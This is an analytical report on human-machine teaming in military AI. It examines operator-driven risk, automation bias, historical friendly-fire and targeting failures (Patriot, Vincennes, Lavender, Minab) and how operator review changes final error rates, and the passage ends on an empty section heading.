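# Human-machine teaming and operator-driven risk in military AI

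## What military human-machine teaming is and where its risks arise

In human-machine teaming, people and a machine pursue the same goal, coordinate their actions and each affect the situation. The machine may be a drone that flies ahead of a crewed aircraft, or software, such as a program that searches video for vehicles. Armed forces worked this way long before today's AI. The Washington think tank CNAS (2021) describes SAGE, an American air-defence system that, from the late 1950s, turned radar reports into tracks and showed its operators which defences were in range. The operators then ordered the engagement.

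Feedback separates a team from a person using a tool. Kaushal, Lynch and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Human–Machine Teaming*, compare artillery with a drone. A gunner knows what an artillery piece can do, and the gun produces no information that the gunner has to take into account. A drone that classifies targets produces information that changes what its operators do next, and their new orders change what the drone does. Kaushal and colleagues use "teaming" mostly for physical tasks and call joint work on decisions "collaboration". Nurkin and Siegel (2023), in *Battlefield Applications for Human-Machine Teaming*, argue for a wider sense of "teaming", because most interactions between people and AI involve software with no physical form. They count four elements, which are the people, the machine, the interaction between them, and the interface (the displays and controls through which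 they interact). The wider sense suits risk assessment better, because a wrong label on a screen can cause deaths just as a drone's wrong turn can.

Some researchers dislike the word "team". The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman argued in 2021 that it misleads people into expecting a perfect partner, and he preferred terms such as "supertools". The US National Academies' scientific advisory report *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) kept the word because the people and the software depend on each other's work. It also rejected the idea that a team's members must be equal in authority or responsibility. Shneiderman's concern still applies, because an analyst who thinks of software as a colleague may expect it to have judgement that it lacks.

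In 2026 the American armed forces use such software on a large scale. The Maven Smart System, developed by Palantir and owned by the government, combines drone video, satellite imagery, maps and intelligence reports for analysts and commanders. It has more than 100,000 users, according to a Pentagon official cited in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access across its enterprise* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a wider licence for the Marine Corps took effect on 1 October. The licence covers every command in the service, and some 5,500 Marines had used the system in a single month before the summer's training summit, according to *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026). Terrill also relays a claim by defence officials that they used Maven to identify and bomb more than 2,000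 targets in Iran in the first 96 hours of Operation Epic Fury, an average of about one every three minutes. This figure does not show how many people shared the work, how long each of them looked, or how many of the targets were what the operators believed them to be.

### Decision support, weapons and "the loop"

Maven is a decision-support system, meaning software that detects, ranks or recommends and leaves the action to a person. By contrast, the US Department of Defense defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an ..." (quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems*, 2023). The definition comes from Directive 3000.09, which the department issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It is a convenient reference, but states have no agreed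 definition of lethal autonomous weapons in international forums (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

The directive also has a category for semi-autonomous weapons, which can engage only the targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. Many people describe these differences by the operator's place in a decision loop. A machine with a human *in* the loop waits until a person acts, while a machine with a human *on* the loop proceeds by itself as a person watches and can stop it. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) roughly matches "in the loop" to semi-autonomous weapons and "on the loop" to operator-supervised autonomous weapons.

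These labels describe how a machine is used as much as the machine itself. Anduril, an American arms company, has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, and the drone can carry out a whole mission by itself. Yet Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision on each target, which, as Just Security points out, puts the operator back in the loop. A change of procedure could therefore move the same drone into another category. It can also be unclear which targets an operator has selected. If an operator approves a strike on a particular formation of tanks, and the tanks scatter to find cover before the drones arrive, that approval may or may not allow the drones to hunt for single tanks.

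The boundary with decision support is also under pressure. Targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April 2026 anticipates a move from systems in which a human initiates each action to systems in which AI initiates actions and humans monitor them, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* (2026), a Bloomberg News report. A Pentagon official responded that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. *Defining Autonomy* (2026), from CSIS, another Washington think tank, argues for treating the chain of steps that leads to a strike as a weapon system in its own right.

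Assessors don't need to settle that legal dispute to see that "in the loop" specifies when a person acts, but not whether that person had the time, information and skill to disagree with the machine.

### One detection, from camera to decision

In a simple decision-support system, a model marks vehicles in drone video, an analyst reviews the marks, and a commander approves action. The model has learned from many images in which people drew boxes around vehicles and labeled them. For each new frame, it produces boxes, each with a label and a score between 0 and 1. The software shows the analyst only the boxes that score above a threshold.

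Suppose the drone is circling over farmland at planting time, and a truck loaded with irrigation pipes drives into view. The model's training images came from dry, open country, where almost every truck carrying long tubes was a rocket launcher. Whoever fielded the model over farmland relied on a training-data assumption, a condition that must hold where the model is used for its learned patterns to stay valid. Here the assumption was that a truck carrying long tubes is a launcher, but in this area such a truck usually belongs to a farmer.

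The model then labels the truck "launcher" with a score of 0.91. The score measures how strongly the image fits patterns in the training set, so it does not guarantee that nine in ten such labels are right in this valley. If the model has no label for a farm truck with pipes, it can only give the truck a different label or leave it unmarked.

Before the flight, an operator decided to set the threshold at 0.8, so the box appears on the screen. The analyst, with forty other marks waiting, looks at a red outline labeled "launcher", sees tubes, and confirms. The commander then receives a symbol on a map and the word "confirmed", without the video or the score. The analyst saw the label before forming any view of the truck, so the analyst's check was not independent of the system's. But to the commander they appear to be two separate checks that agree, and the commander approves the strike.

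Better images, a different threshold, a second source or a slower look might each have saved the driver. It is therefore hard to name a single cause, and an investigator who blames only the model or only the analyst will fix only part of the problem. The Pentagon's 2012 directive lists human error and "human-machine interaction failures" among the possible causes of failure, alongside malfunctions, coding errors and cyber attacks, as quoted in an article by the Federation of American Scientists.

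### Operator-driven risk

Operator-driven risk is the part of the risk of harm that depends on what operators do with the system. "Operator" must be defined broadly here to cover anyone who sets up the system, reads its outputs, approves them or acts on them, including commanders. Human Rights Watch (2023), comparing the two versions of the Pentagon's directive, observed that it uses the term more narrowly, for the person who operates a platform or weapon. An assessment using that definition might exclude both the analyst and the commander in the farmland case.

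The truck driver died because an operator accepted a wrong output, which is the form of operator-driven risk that gets most of the attention. Operators can also reject a correct output. Suppose the model correctly marks a launcher under a camouflage net, but the analyst has seen too many false alarms that morning and dismisses it. An hour later, the launcher fires on a friendly column. The same error can harm civilians if the analyst dismisses a correct "ambulance" mark.

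Operators can also use the system outside its operating envelope, the range of conditions in which it has been shown to work well enough. For example, a commander who is pleased with the system in summer might keep using it when snow arrives, or use it over a city when evaluators tested it only over open roads. The software has not changed, and the test report is still accurate for the conditions it covers.

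The last of the four forms is wrong set-up, where someone loads an old version of the model, picks the wrong list of vehicle types or sets the threshold badly. A threshold that is too low gives the analyst too many false marks, while one that is too high leaves real vehicles unmarked, so even a careful analyst has no mark to correct. Like use outside the envelope, a bad setting can spoil a whole day's outputs, and people who review those outputs one by one may have no way of knowing.

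Many wrong acceptances stem from what psychologists call automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation and discount evidence against it. This bias leads to two kinds of error. One is acting on bad advice, as when the analyst confirms the farm truck despite the visible irrigation sprinklers. The other is missing something the model failed to mark, as when an analyst overlooks a vehicle after coming to assume that unmarked stretches of road are empty. In experiments, how often people make these errors depends heavily on the task.

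The goal is calibrated reliance, which means relying on the system where it performs well and not where it performs badly. General suspicion reduces wrong acceptances but increases wrong rejections and takes more time. With calibrated reliance, the analyst might quickly accept marks on open roads but return to the raw video for anything near a farm. This is demanding because the analyst must know where the model is weak, recognise those conditions on the screen and have time to act. The National Academies committee set similar conditions for a team to do better than its human or its AI alone. The people must be able to understand and predict the system's behaviour, trust it appropriately, make accurate decisions from its input, and control it in time.

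### Why automation makes the remaining work harder

Leaving the difficult cases to a person may not be a safe way to divide work between humans and machines. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) makes the classic argument for this, using chemical plants and similar industrial processes, with examples from the flight deck. Bainbridge observed that designers tend to regard the operator as unreliable and automate whatever they can. The operator is left with an arbitrary collection of tasks that nobody knew how to automate.

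Those tasks are mostly of two types: watching the automatic system, and taking over when it fails. Taking over requires skill, which fades without use. Bainbridge described how an experienced plant operator moves a process smoothly to a new level with very few actions, while a novice makes it swing back and forth around the target. After a long spell of watching, the expert may perform like the novice. Knowledge of the process also fades, and classroom teaching does little to replace it, since people learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. An operator also needs to know the present state of the plant. In manually run plants, operators would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to learn it. Operators are called to take over when something has already gone wrong, so they need more skill and a lighter workload than usual.

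Monitoring an automated system is also difficult. Bainbridge cited laboratory studies of vigilance in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happened. Making operators write a log does not solve this, because people can copy down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge also called checking the computer's decisions "an impossible task", since the operator has no sound basis for judging which ones to accept if engineers installed the computer because it decides better than the operator.

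Much of this, though not all, applies to the analyst with the drone video. As the model becomes more accurate, wrong marks become rarer, and the analyst's job becomes more like the kind of watching that people do badly. An analyst who only reviews boxes also gets less practice at finding vehicles in raw video, a skill needed when the model misses one. Bainbridge suspected that the first operators of automated plants relied on skills from their years of manual work that their successors would never acquire, and the same could happen in an intelligence unit within a few postings. The "impossible task" applies less well here, because a person can often see that a truck is a farm truck, whatever the score beside it. It applies better where software ranks targets by combining thousands of reports that no analyst could read in the time allowed.

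Faster and more reliable machines have not solved the problem. Baxter and colleagues (2012), in *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, reviewed three domains that depend on technology and found that the old ironies remained, with new ones in cloud computing. Their case studies support the claim that the problem persists but do not measure its size. Current military advice can create the same problem. Kaushal and colleagues recommend that armed forces delegate as many tasks as possible to machines and move people to the boundaries of what machines can do. They expect this to free attention for harder thinking, and in a well-staffed headquarters it may. Bainbridge would reply that people also learn to handle hard cases by working on easy ones.

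Bainbridge proposed practical remedies, including a short period of manual work in every shift, or simulator practice where that is impossible, and automatic systems whose failures are easy to notice. Where operators must check a computer's decisions in detail, she wanted the computer to reach them by methods and at a speed that people can follow, even if this made it less efficient. She doubted that more checking always helps, and cited a 1980 study by Ephrath in which computer aid made overall performance worse because operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their work. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, those that rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training, which is awkward for a defence ministry's budget.

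## What past cases show about data, software and operators

Four military cases show that problems like those Bainbridge described also appear in systems that help people kill. In each case it helps to separate what people had assumed, what the software did and what the operators did, because public argument tends to focus on only one of these. The quality of the evidence varies. Official inquiries examined the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 and the USS Vincennes disaster of 1988. Most of what the public knows about Lavender, an Israeli targeting system, comes from anonymous officers whose account the Israeli military disputes. The Pentagon has not released its investigation of the 2026 school strike in Minab, Iran.

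### Patriot: rules from a different war

Patriot is an American ground-based air-defence system. Its radar tracks objects in the sky, its computer classifies them, and a small crew supervises the launchers from a control station. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorises the shot. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. Engineers wrote the rules Patriot uses to classify objects, whereas the vehicle detector in the farmland case learned its categories from examples. Someone could in principle have read and challenged the assumptions in Patriot's rules, but written assumptions can be just as wrong for the place of use as learned ones.

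*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) is a history of Patriot by an engineering psychologist who first worked on the system in the late 1970s. One of the contractor's engineers told Hawley that the logic of Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an anti-ballistic-missile system of the early 1970s. Safeguard was designed to intercept the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space, while Patriot works in the more crowded air below, where it is much easier to mistake one object for another. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode. But in the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi Scud missiles left too little time for operators to handle each step, so crews switched to automatic. The Army came home very confident in the system. Hawley warned against this confidence in an unpublished 1992 paper. The Army went on to reduce both the training and the experience of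 its crews.

In the 2003 Iraq war, crews of the Patriot air defense system followed a largely automatic procedure designed for heavy missile attacks, and their training had taught them to trust the software. This setup was a poor match for a war in which friendly flights far outnumbered enemy missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, counted nine engagements of Iraqi ballistic missiles in 30 days, amid some 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for every missile engaged.

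### The Tornado

On the night of 22 March 2003, an American Patriot crew shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both airmen. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British board of inquiry, describes the sequence of events. The crew was watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on its screen marked the jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, heading straight for the battery. The crew's equipment sent an IFF ("identification friend or foe") query, which a friendly aircraft answers automatically with a code, but received no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

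Patriot's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide, and the Tornado met them as it began its descent. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. Patriot also relied on friendly aircraft to answer its identification friend or foe (IFF) queries, but the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely in the power supply, and nothing in the cockpit alerted the airmen to it.

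A missing IFF reply was weaker evidence of an enemy than the rules implied. The Defense Science Board found that the encrypted form of IFF had performed "very poorly" in the war, as it had in many exercises. Even if IFF had been reliable and only one friendly flight in 1,000 had failed to answer, 41,000 flights would have produced 41 silent friendly tracks, compared with nine enemy missiles. A silent track would then have been a friend more often than an enemy, so the decision would have depended almost entirely on the flight-profile criteria, which were too broad.

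The crew complied with the rules of engagement. They had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The training focused on generic threats rather than on Iraq's weapons or on recognising false alarms. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they reached their headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery and had no wider picture of the airspace. They also lacked the codes for a simpler, unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. The board counted this as a contributory factor, although the codes could have helped only if the Tornado's fault had left that mode working.

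If the crew had waited, the Tornado's path would have changed and the software would probably have reclassified it, but they had a strong reason not to wait because they believed a missile was coming at them.

The British and American authorities emphasised different causes. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command, which ran the war, blamed the aircraft's transponder and concluded that the missile crew had fired in perceived self-defence and within the rules. The British board listed the faulty IFF as one of eight contributory factors. The cause that investigators emphasise determines what people repair. The British recommended a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure, which would help Tornado crews. Tighter missile criteria would also protect other friendly aircraft that do not respond to IFF.

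### The F/A-18

After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. According to Hawley, they left the system in automatic mode but had batteries put their launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until someone returned a launcher to "ready".

On 2 April, the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Hawley attributes the false track to radar interference. The tactical director, who supervised several batteries from the battalion's command post, ordered them to bring their launchers to ready. He wanted them to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's own seeker found no ballistic missile and homed in on a US Navy F/A-18 instead. The strike killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, who was returning to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk.

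Commanders had added the standby step to give people more control, but in automatic mode an order to prepare had the same effect as an order to fire. Nobody had changed the software, so repeating its tests would not have revealed the danger, though rehearsing the new procedure with a false track might have.

In a public summary described in NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, Central Command found that two batteries had misidentified the jet as an Iraqi missile and that soldiers had violated launch procedures, but it did not explain why the batteries had made the mistake. Hawley believes instead that the crew shot at a missile that was never there and may not have known that they had hit a jet. If he is right, tighter criteria for telling jets from missiles would do little to prevent a similar shootdown, because the track had no object behind it. The summary took more than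 20 months to appear because the head of Central Command had asked for a review of the findings, according to a spokeswoman quoted by Ricks (2004) in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet*.

An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the interceptor in flight. Hawley considered this hindsight bias, because the crews in both shootdowns had done what their training and commanders had taught them. He had a stake in this view, since the shootdowns bore out a warning he had given in 1992. But the Defense Science Board also criticised the automatic procedures and the training to trust the software, and called for operators to have more control.

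After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its permission, even in self-defence, and they fired no more missiles in that campaign. Hawley notes that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for seeking permission to be practical, so the restriction largely ended Patriot's role in the campaign. The Army later taught trainees to question the system's classifications, but Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar incidents still occurred in tests when events did not go as scripted. In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg also shot down a friendly aircraft, a Navy F/A-18. Many problems contributed, some of them systemic, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

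### USS Vincennes: a correct track, misread

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's combat system, Aegis, was meant mainly to defend against mass air and missile attacks on the open ocean. That day, the ship was fighting Iranian gunboats in the narrow strait, beneath a civilian air route.

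Aegis tracked the airliner correctly. A Navy investigation led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty found from the ship's recorded data that the aircraft had been climbing and sending a civilian IFF code. But operators on the ship had reported that it was descending and gaining speed, and had linked it to a code they associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The captain, Will Rogers, had only a few minutes to decide, and ordered the launch.

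The code may have resulted from a set-up error. An operator had aimed the IFF query at the airport at Bandar Abbas, which military aircraft also used, and did not move it to follow the airliner. A reply from a military aircraft on the ground could therefore have appeared to come from the airliner.

The reported descent is harder to explain. The large displays did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so operators had to read changing numbers on a small screen and work out the trend. Fogarty's investigators suggested that stress and expectation had distorted what people read. The crew had reason to expect an attack. The year before, an Iraqi jet had hit the frigate USS Stark with two missiles and killed 37 sailors, and the Stark had not fired in its own defence. Some later analysts suggested instead that Aegis gave the airliner a new track number and the old one went to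 another aircraft that was descending. Anyone who asked about the old number would then have received the other aircraft's data. If so, more of the blame belongs to the system's design.

USS Sides, a frigate nearby, tracked the same flight, and its captain, David Carlson, judged that it was not a threat. His judgment suggests that a crew could have reached the right answer from the available data, although it does not prove that his crew was better, because his ship was not in the gunfight. Iran's government rejected the American account of an honest mistake.

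The investigators concluded that Aegis had worked as designed. That is a fair assessment of the radar and the tracking software, but less so of the displays, because a crew under fire had to work out for themselves whether an aircraft was climbing.

### Lavender: what the labels meant

In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham described Lavender in +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian outlet, drawing on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. Unlike Patriot and Aegis, Lavender reportedly learned from data. According to the officers, it gave people in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how closely their communications and other records resembled those of known militants. Officers chose the score above which a person became a potential target. At one point, it had marked tens of thousands of people.

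The assumption about the training data was that the label "Hamas operative" meant a fighter. One source told Abraham that the people who trained Lavender had used the term loosely and included civil defence workers among the examples. A model trained this way may learn to find people who work for Gaza's Hamas-run administration, many of whom never fight. The officers also said Lavender had wrongly marked relatives of militants and people using a phone that had once belonged to a militant. Those marks rested on the further assumption that a phone stays with the same person.

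Some officers said they spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving a bombing, mainly to check that the person was a man. They also said the military had checked a sample of Lavender's marks by hand and approved its wide use, despite knowing that some marks were wrong. If this is true, much of the operator-driven risk came from the commanders who accepted that level of error and such a short check, because an analyst could have followed the procedure correctly and still approved the killing of a civil defence worker.

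The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence sources and said that analysts must examine each target independently. The military and the officers both say that a person was involved between the software's output and the strike, but they differ on what that person did. No public record shows how long analysts spent on each target, what other evidence they looked at or how many targets they rejected. The officers' account is detailed and comes from several people, so it is hard to dismiss, but outsiders cannot tell how typical their experience was.

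### Minab: a stale record in a fast process

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit a school in Minab, in southern Iran. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) reports that they killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026) cites a count by Drop Site News, an investigative outlet, of at least 156 dead, 120 of them children. It also reports that NPR confirmed a preliminary Pentagon inquiry had found the United States responsible. By late September, the US government had not publicly accepted responsibility.

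The school stood on land that had once belonged to a Revolutionary Guard compound. Satellite images show that walls and separate entrances divided it from the base by 2017, and a 2018 image shows a soccer pitch and play markings. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that American targeting records still listed the site as a Guard facility. One analyst reportedly noticed the changes as early as 2019 but logged them in a system not connected to the main targeting database.

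In this case, people wrongly assumed that a database entry was still current, although the site had changed years earlier. Staff entered it into Maven along with other possible targets, and the school became one of the recommended targets for the first day. No public evidence suggests that a model misclassified an image of the school as a barracks.

People disagree about whether AI shares the blame. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) reported that former officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign blamed the people who gather intelligence and build target lists. US forces then used AI mostly to identify unknown or moving targets, whereas this compound had probably been on a list for years. Albergotti argued that AI probably would not have made the same error, because a closer look at satellite images or an internet search could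 have revealed the school. But much of this account describes what reviewers normally do in the last day or two before a strike. It remained unclear whether anyone had asked for an automated comparison of old and new images of Minab.

Six months later, officials directly involved in the Pentagon's investigation agreed that the intelligence was out of date, but told the Los Angeles Times that some Central Command staff had relied too much on Maven and had expected it to flag stale or inconsistent information. It is not clear where that expectation came from. Palantir responded that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. According to a person familiar with the matter, the company has since added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target. This suggests that, before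 the strike, Maven lacked a check that some users believed it had, but it does not prove that the software caused the error.

The officials also blamed the pace. They said the administration's order for an overwhelming first blow had cut the time for finalising targets. The attack hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Staff used Maven to do in minutes much of the target-list preparation that had taken hours in earlier conflicts. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had dismantled most of the units that work to reduce civilian harm, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. Nobody from these units reviewed the Minab site. Such reviews were routine but not mandatory, and it is unclear whether one would have caught the mistake.

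Witnesses raised a similar concern before Congress in September, warning that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

Both groups of sources trace the error to human intelligence work, but they disagree on whether AI played any part in letting it through. The September account deserves more weight on this point because its sources took part in the investigation and could draw on months of evidence. However, they spoke anonymously about findings that the public cannot read. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* cites a July CNN report that the military had delayed an intelligence review tied to the strike. In October, advisers to Hegseth planned to withhold the investigation's report until at least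 after the November elections, according to sources cited in The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. A Pentagon official said that the investigation was still under way.

United Nations investigators went further than the Pentagon, finding reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime and that the American failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence". That judgement concerns the conduct of the United States as a whole and does not establish how much Maven contributed.

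### What recurs, and what four cases cannot show

Several of the assumptions had once been sound, or were sound in other settings. Safeguard's logic suited the edge of space, and the Minab compound had been a military site. But if the officers are right, Lavender's labels were too loose from the start.

Checks also tended to depend on the information they were supposed to test. The Tornado's attackers had little information beyond the symbol on their screen and the lack of an IFF response. At Minab, a reviewer who trusted the target record would have repeated its error. Another reviewer reading the same record does little to fix this, but a recent photograph of the school might have helped more.

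Design explains some of these failures better than others. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), an advocacy report from ARI, calls brittleness (a system's inability to cope with unusual situations), opacity and vulnerability to deliberate attack "upstream design problems, not operator problems". It argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system is in service. The Tornado's broad missile criteria support this view. The F/A-18 case fits it less well, because commanders introduced the standby procedure in the middle of a war. The cuts to the civilian-harm teams were also decisions about how to use and staff a process, which an inspection of the software before purchase would not have covered.

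Crews had little time in both Patriot shootdowns and on the Vincennes, and the officers and officials described hurried reviews in Gaza and before Minab. But there is no record of what the same people would have decided with more time, so these cases cannot show how much the hurry mattered. Laboratory experiments can vary the time while keeping other conditions constant.

The four cases are also a biased sample, because each became known through deaths that followed a decision to attack. They leave out the opposite error, when operators reject a correct warning or fail to act, as on the Stark. Someone who read only these cases might conclude that operators should always be more suspicious, which could get a crew killed in a real missile attack. The cases also don't show that people do better without automation. The Defense Science Board recorded another incident in the 2003 campaign, in which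 an American pilot fired on a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy missile system.

Past cases also cannot provide an error rate. Patriot's 2003 record is the best documented, but even there the rate depends heavily on what one counts. Two of the 11 engagements hit friendly aircraft, which is almost one in five, but two shootdowns in 41,000 coalition flights is about one in 20,000. The Defense Science Board judged the missile defence a substantial success, since Patriot units engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, with eight confirmed successes and one probable. Neither error rate includes the times a crew saw a false missile on the screen and held fire. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of close calls in the 1991 war, but gives no count. Without a count of such cases, nobody can tell whether Patriot crews stopped most of the system's errors or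 very few.

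## Why a model's test score does not predict the outcome

A supplier's claim that a model is 95% accurate, like Patriot's 2003 record, does not show how many of the system's errors its operators stop. Testers calculate accuracy by running the model on examples whose answers they already know and counting how often it is right. In service, operators review the outputs, correcting some errors and changing some right answers to wrong ones.

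### From the model's error rate to the final one

Let e be the share of the model's outputs that are wrong. The catch rate, c, is the share of those wrong outputs that operators correct. The wrongful override rate, w, is the share of the model's correct outputs that operators reject or change for the worse.

Operators leave a share 1 − c of the wrong outputs uncorrected, which adds e(1 − c) to the final error rate. They also spoil a share w of the correct outputs, which adds (1 − e)w. The final error rate, E, is the sum:

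E = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)w

Without review, the final error rate would simply be e. Subtracting E from e leaves ec − (1 − e)w, so review helps only if

ec > (1 − e)w

Operator review reduces errors only if operators correct more errors than they introduce. This gets harder as the model becomes more accurate, because operators see more correct outputs that they could wrongly override and fewer errors that they could correct. A model that is 95% accurate produces 19 correct outputs for every wrong one, so operators who wrongly override 2% of the correct outputs must catch more than 38% of the wrong ones (19 times 2%) for their review to help. At the same override rate, they must catch more than 18% with a 90% accurate model. With a 99% accurate model, they would do net harm even if they caught every error, because in 10,000 outputs they would fix 100 and spoil 198.

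### How a 95% model can lose to a 90% one

At a 2024 conference session on military AI, Helmer, Boardman and colleagues remarked that a system whose AI is 95% reliable may be less reliable overall than one whose AI is 90% reliable, if its operators struggle to fix the remaining errors (*Human-centred Test and Evaluation of Military AI*). They gave no figures for the operators, but this can happen without extreme ones. For example, if operators wrongly override 2% of correct outputs from either model, and fix 20% of the 95% model's errors but 70% of the 90% model's, the final output is correct 94.1% of the time with the 95% model and 95.2% of the time with the 90% model.

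| | 95% model | 90% model |
|---|---|---|
| Errors that operators miss, e(1 − c) | 4.0% | 3.0% |
| Errors that operators introduce, (1 − e)w | 1.9% | 1.8% |
| Final error rate, E | 5.9% | 4.8% |

Review halves the errors of the 90% model. It makes the 95% model worse than it would have been with nobody checking it.

The example gives the two models different catch rates, and a supplier could fairly object to that. If c and w are the same for both models, the more accurate model has the lower final error rate as long as c and w add up to less than 100%. With a 70% catch rate, the 95% model would have a final error rate of 3.4%. The objection therefore depends on the catch rate being the same for both models, and there are several reasons to expect that it differs.

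Bainbridge described how hard it is to stay alert when little goes wrong. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output where mistakes have severe consequences, argues that checking can therefore cost more as output becomes more accurate. It cites an analysis by Bastani and Cachon in which the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises with the AI's accuracy.

Some errors are easier to anticipate than others. Brookings' *The testing and explainability challenge facing human-machine teaming* gives the example of a machine that is 90% accurate overall but fails every time in poor visibility. Its operators could learn to ignore it in fog. If a model made half as many errors but scattered them across all conditions, operators would not know when to ignore it. *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (Bansal et al., 2020) mathematically analyzes a case in which a person either relies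 on the AI's answer or checks it. It shows that a less accurate model can be more useful if it gives more correct answers that the person can safely accept without checking. The mathematical analysis in *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) similarly finds that a less accurate AI can lead to better decisions if its confidence scores separate its right answers from its wrong ones more clearly.

Two models with similar scores can also create different amounts of work, because some errors take longer to fix than others. In *Comparing Zealous and Restrained AI Recommendations in a Real-World Human-AI Collaboration Task* (Xu, Lien and Höllerer, 2023), 78 professional annotators had to mark every face in a set of videos so that the faces could be blurred. Some worked alone, while others started from the marks of one of two AIs with similar overall scores. The "zealous" AI found more faces than the "restrained"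 one but also made more false marks. Annotators could delete a false mark with two clicks, but to add a missing face they had to draw a box and adjust it over many frames. Those with the zealous AI finished sooner and found more faces. The same setting could be worse for a strike cell, because a false mark that goes uncorrected may kill someone in targeting, whereas in this task it only blurs something like a lamp post.

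Two systems with similar scores can also need very different amounts of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of two AI systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. Those systems were software agents rather than target detectors, but a headquarters that chose between two detectors on accuracy alone could similarly misjudge how many reviewers it needed.

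### When targets are rare

A single accuracy figure is especially misleading when most of the objects a model classifies are harmless. Suppose 10,000 vehicles pass through an area and 100 of them are military. The model marks 90 of the military vehicles as military, but also 495 of the 9,900 civilian ones. It classifies almost 95% of the vehicles correctly, yet only 90 of its 585 marks, or about 15%, are on military vehicles. A program that never marked anything would be 99% accurate, even though it would miss every military vehicle.

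The share of a model's marks that are correct depends heavily on the proportion of targets in the test set. If testers had used 5,000 military and 5,000 civilian vehicles, the same model would have made 4,500 correct marks and 250 false ones. They could have truthfully reported that 95% of its marks were right.

Suppose an analyst reviews the 585 marks. A careful analyst approves 95% of the true marks and 10% of the false ones, while a hurried analyst approves 98% of the true marks and 40% of the false ones.

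| | Careful reviewer | Hurried reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Military vehicles approved | about 86 | about 88 |
| Civilian vehicles approved | about 50 | 198 |
| Share of approvals that are correct | 63% | 31% |
| Final error rate over all 10,000 vehicles | 0.6% | 2.1% |

The hurried reviewer approves two or three more military vehicles and about 150 more civilian ones. The final error rate barely reflects this difference, because it includes more than 9,000 civilian vehicles that the model correctly left unmarked. Someone who reads only the bottom row would see a system that is right 98% of the time, although more than two-thirds of its approvals are wrong. An assessor therefore needs separate counts of wrong approvals and missed targets, which have very different consequences. Neither reviewer finds the ten military vehicles that the model missed, because both check only what the model marked.

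Checking marks more carefully takes more time. At 20 seconds a mark, the review takes 3.25 hours. At three minutes a mark, it takes 29 hours, or more than three eight-hour shifts. One analyst who has to finish in a single shift has 49 seconds for each mark. Whoever sets the staffing and the deadline therefore has a large influence on c and w, but the model's test report includes neither decision.

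The outcome also depends on how many decisions are made. *Flow-by-Flow* gives the example of a review agency that receives three times as many applications after AI makes them easier to develop. If better screening halves the agency's error rate, it still approves 50% more harmful applications than before. The same arithmetic applies to a headquarters that triples the number of targets it handles.

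### Why the two error rates cannot be multiplied

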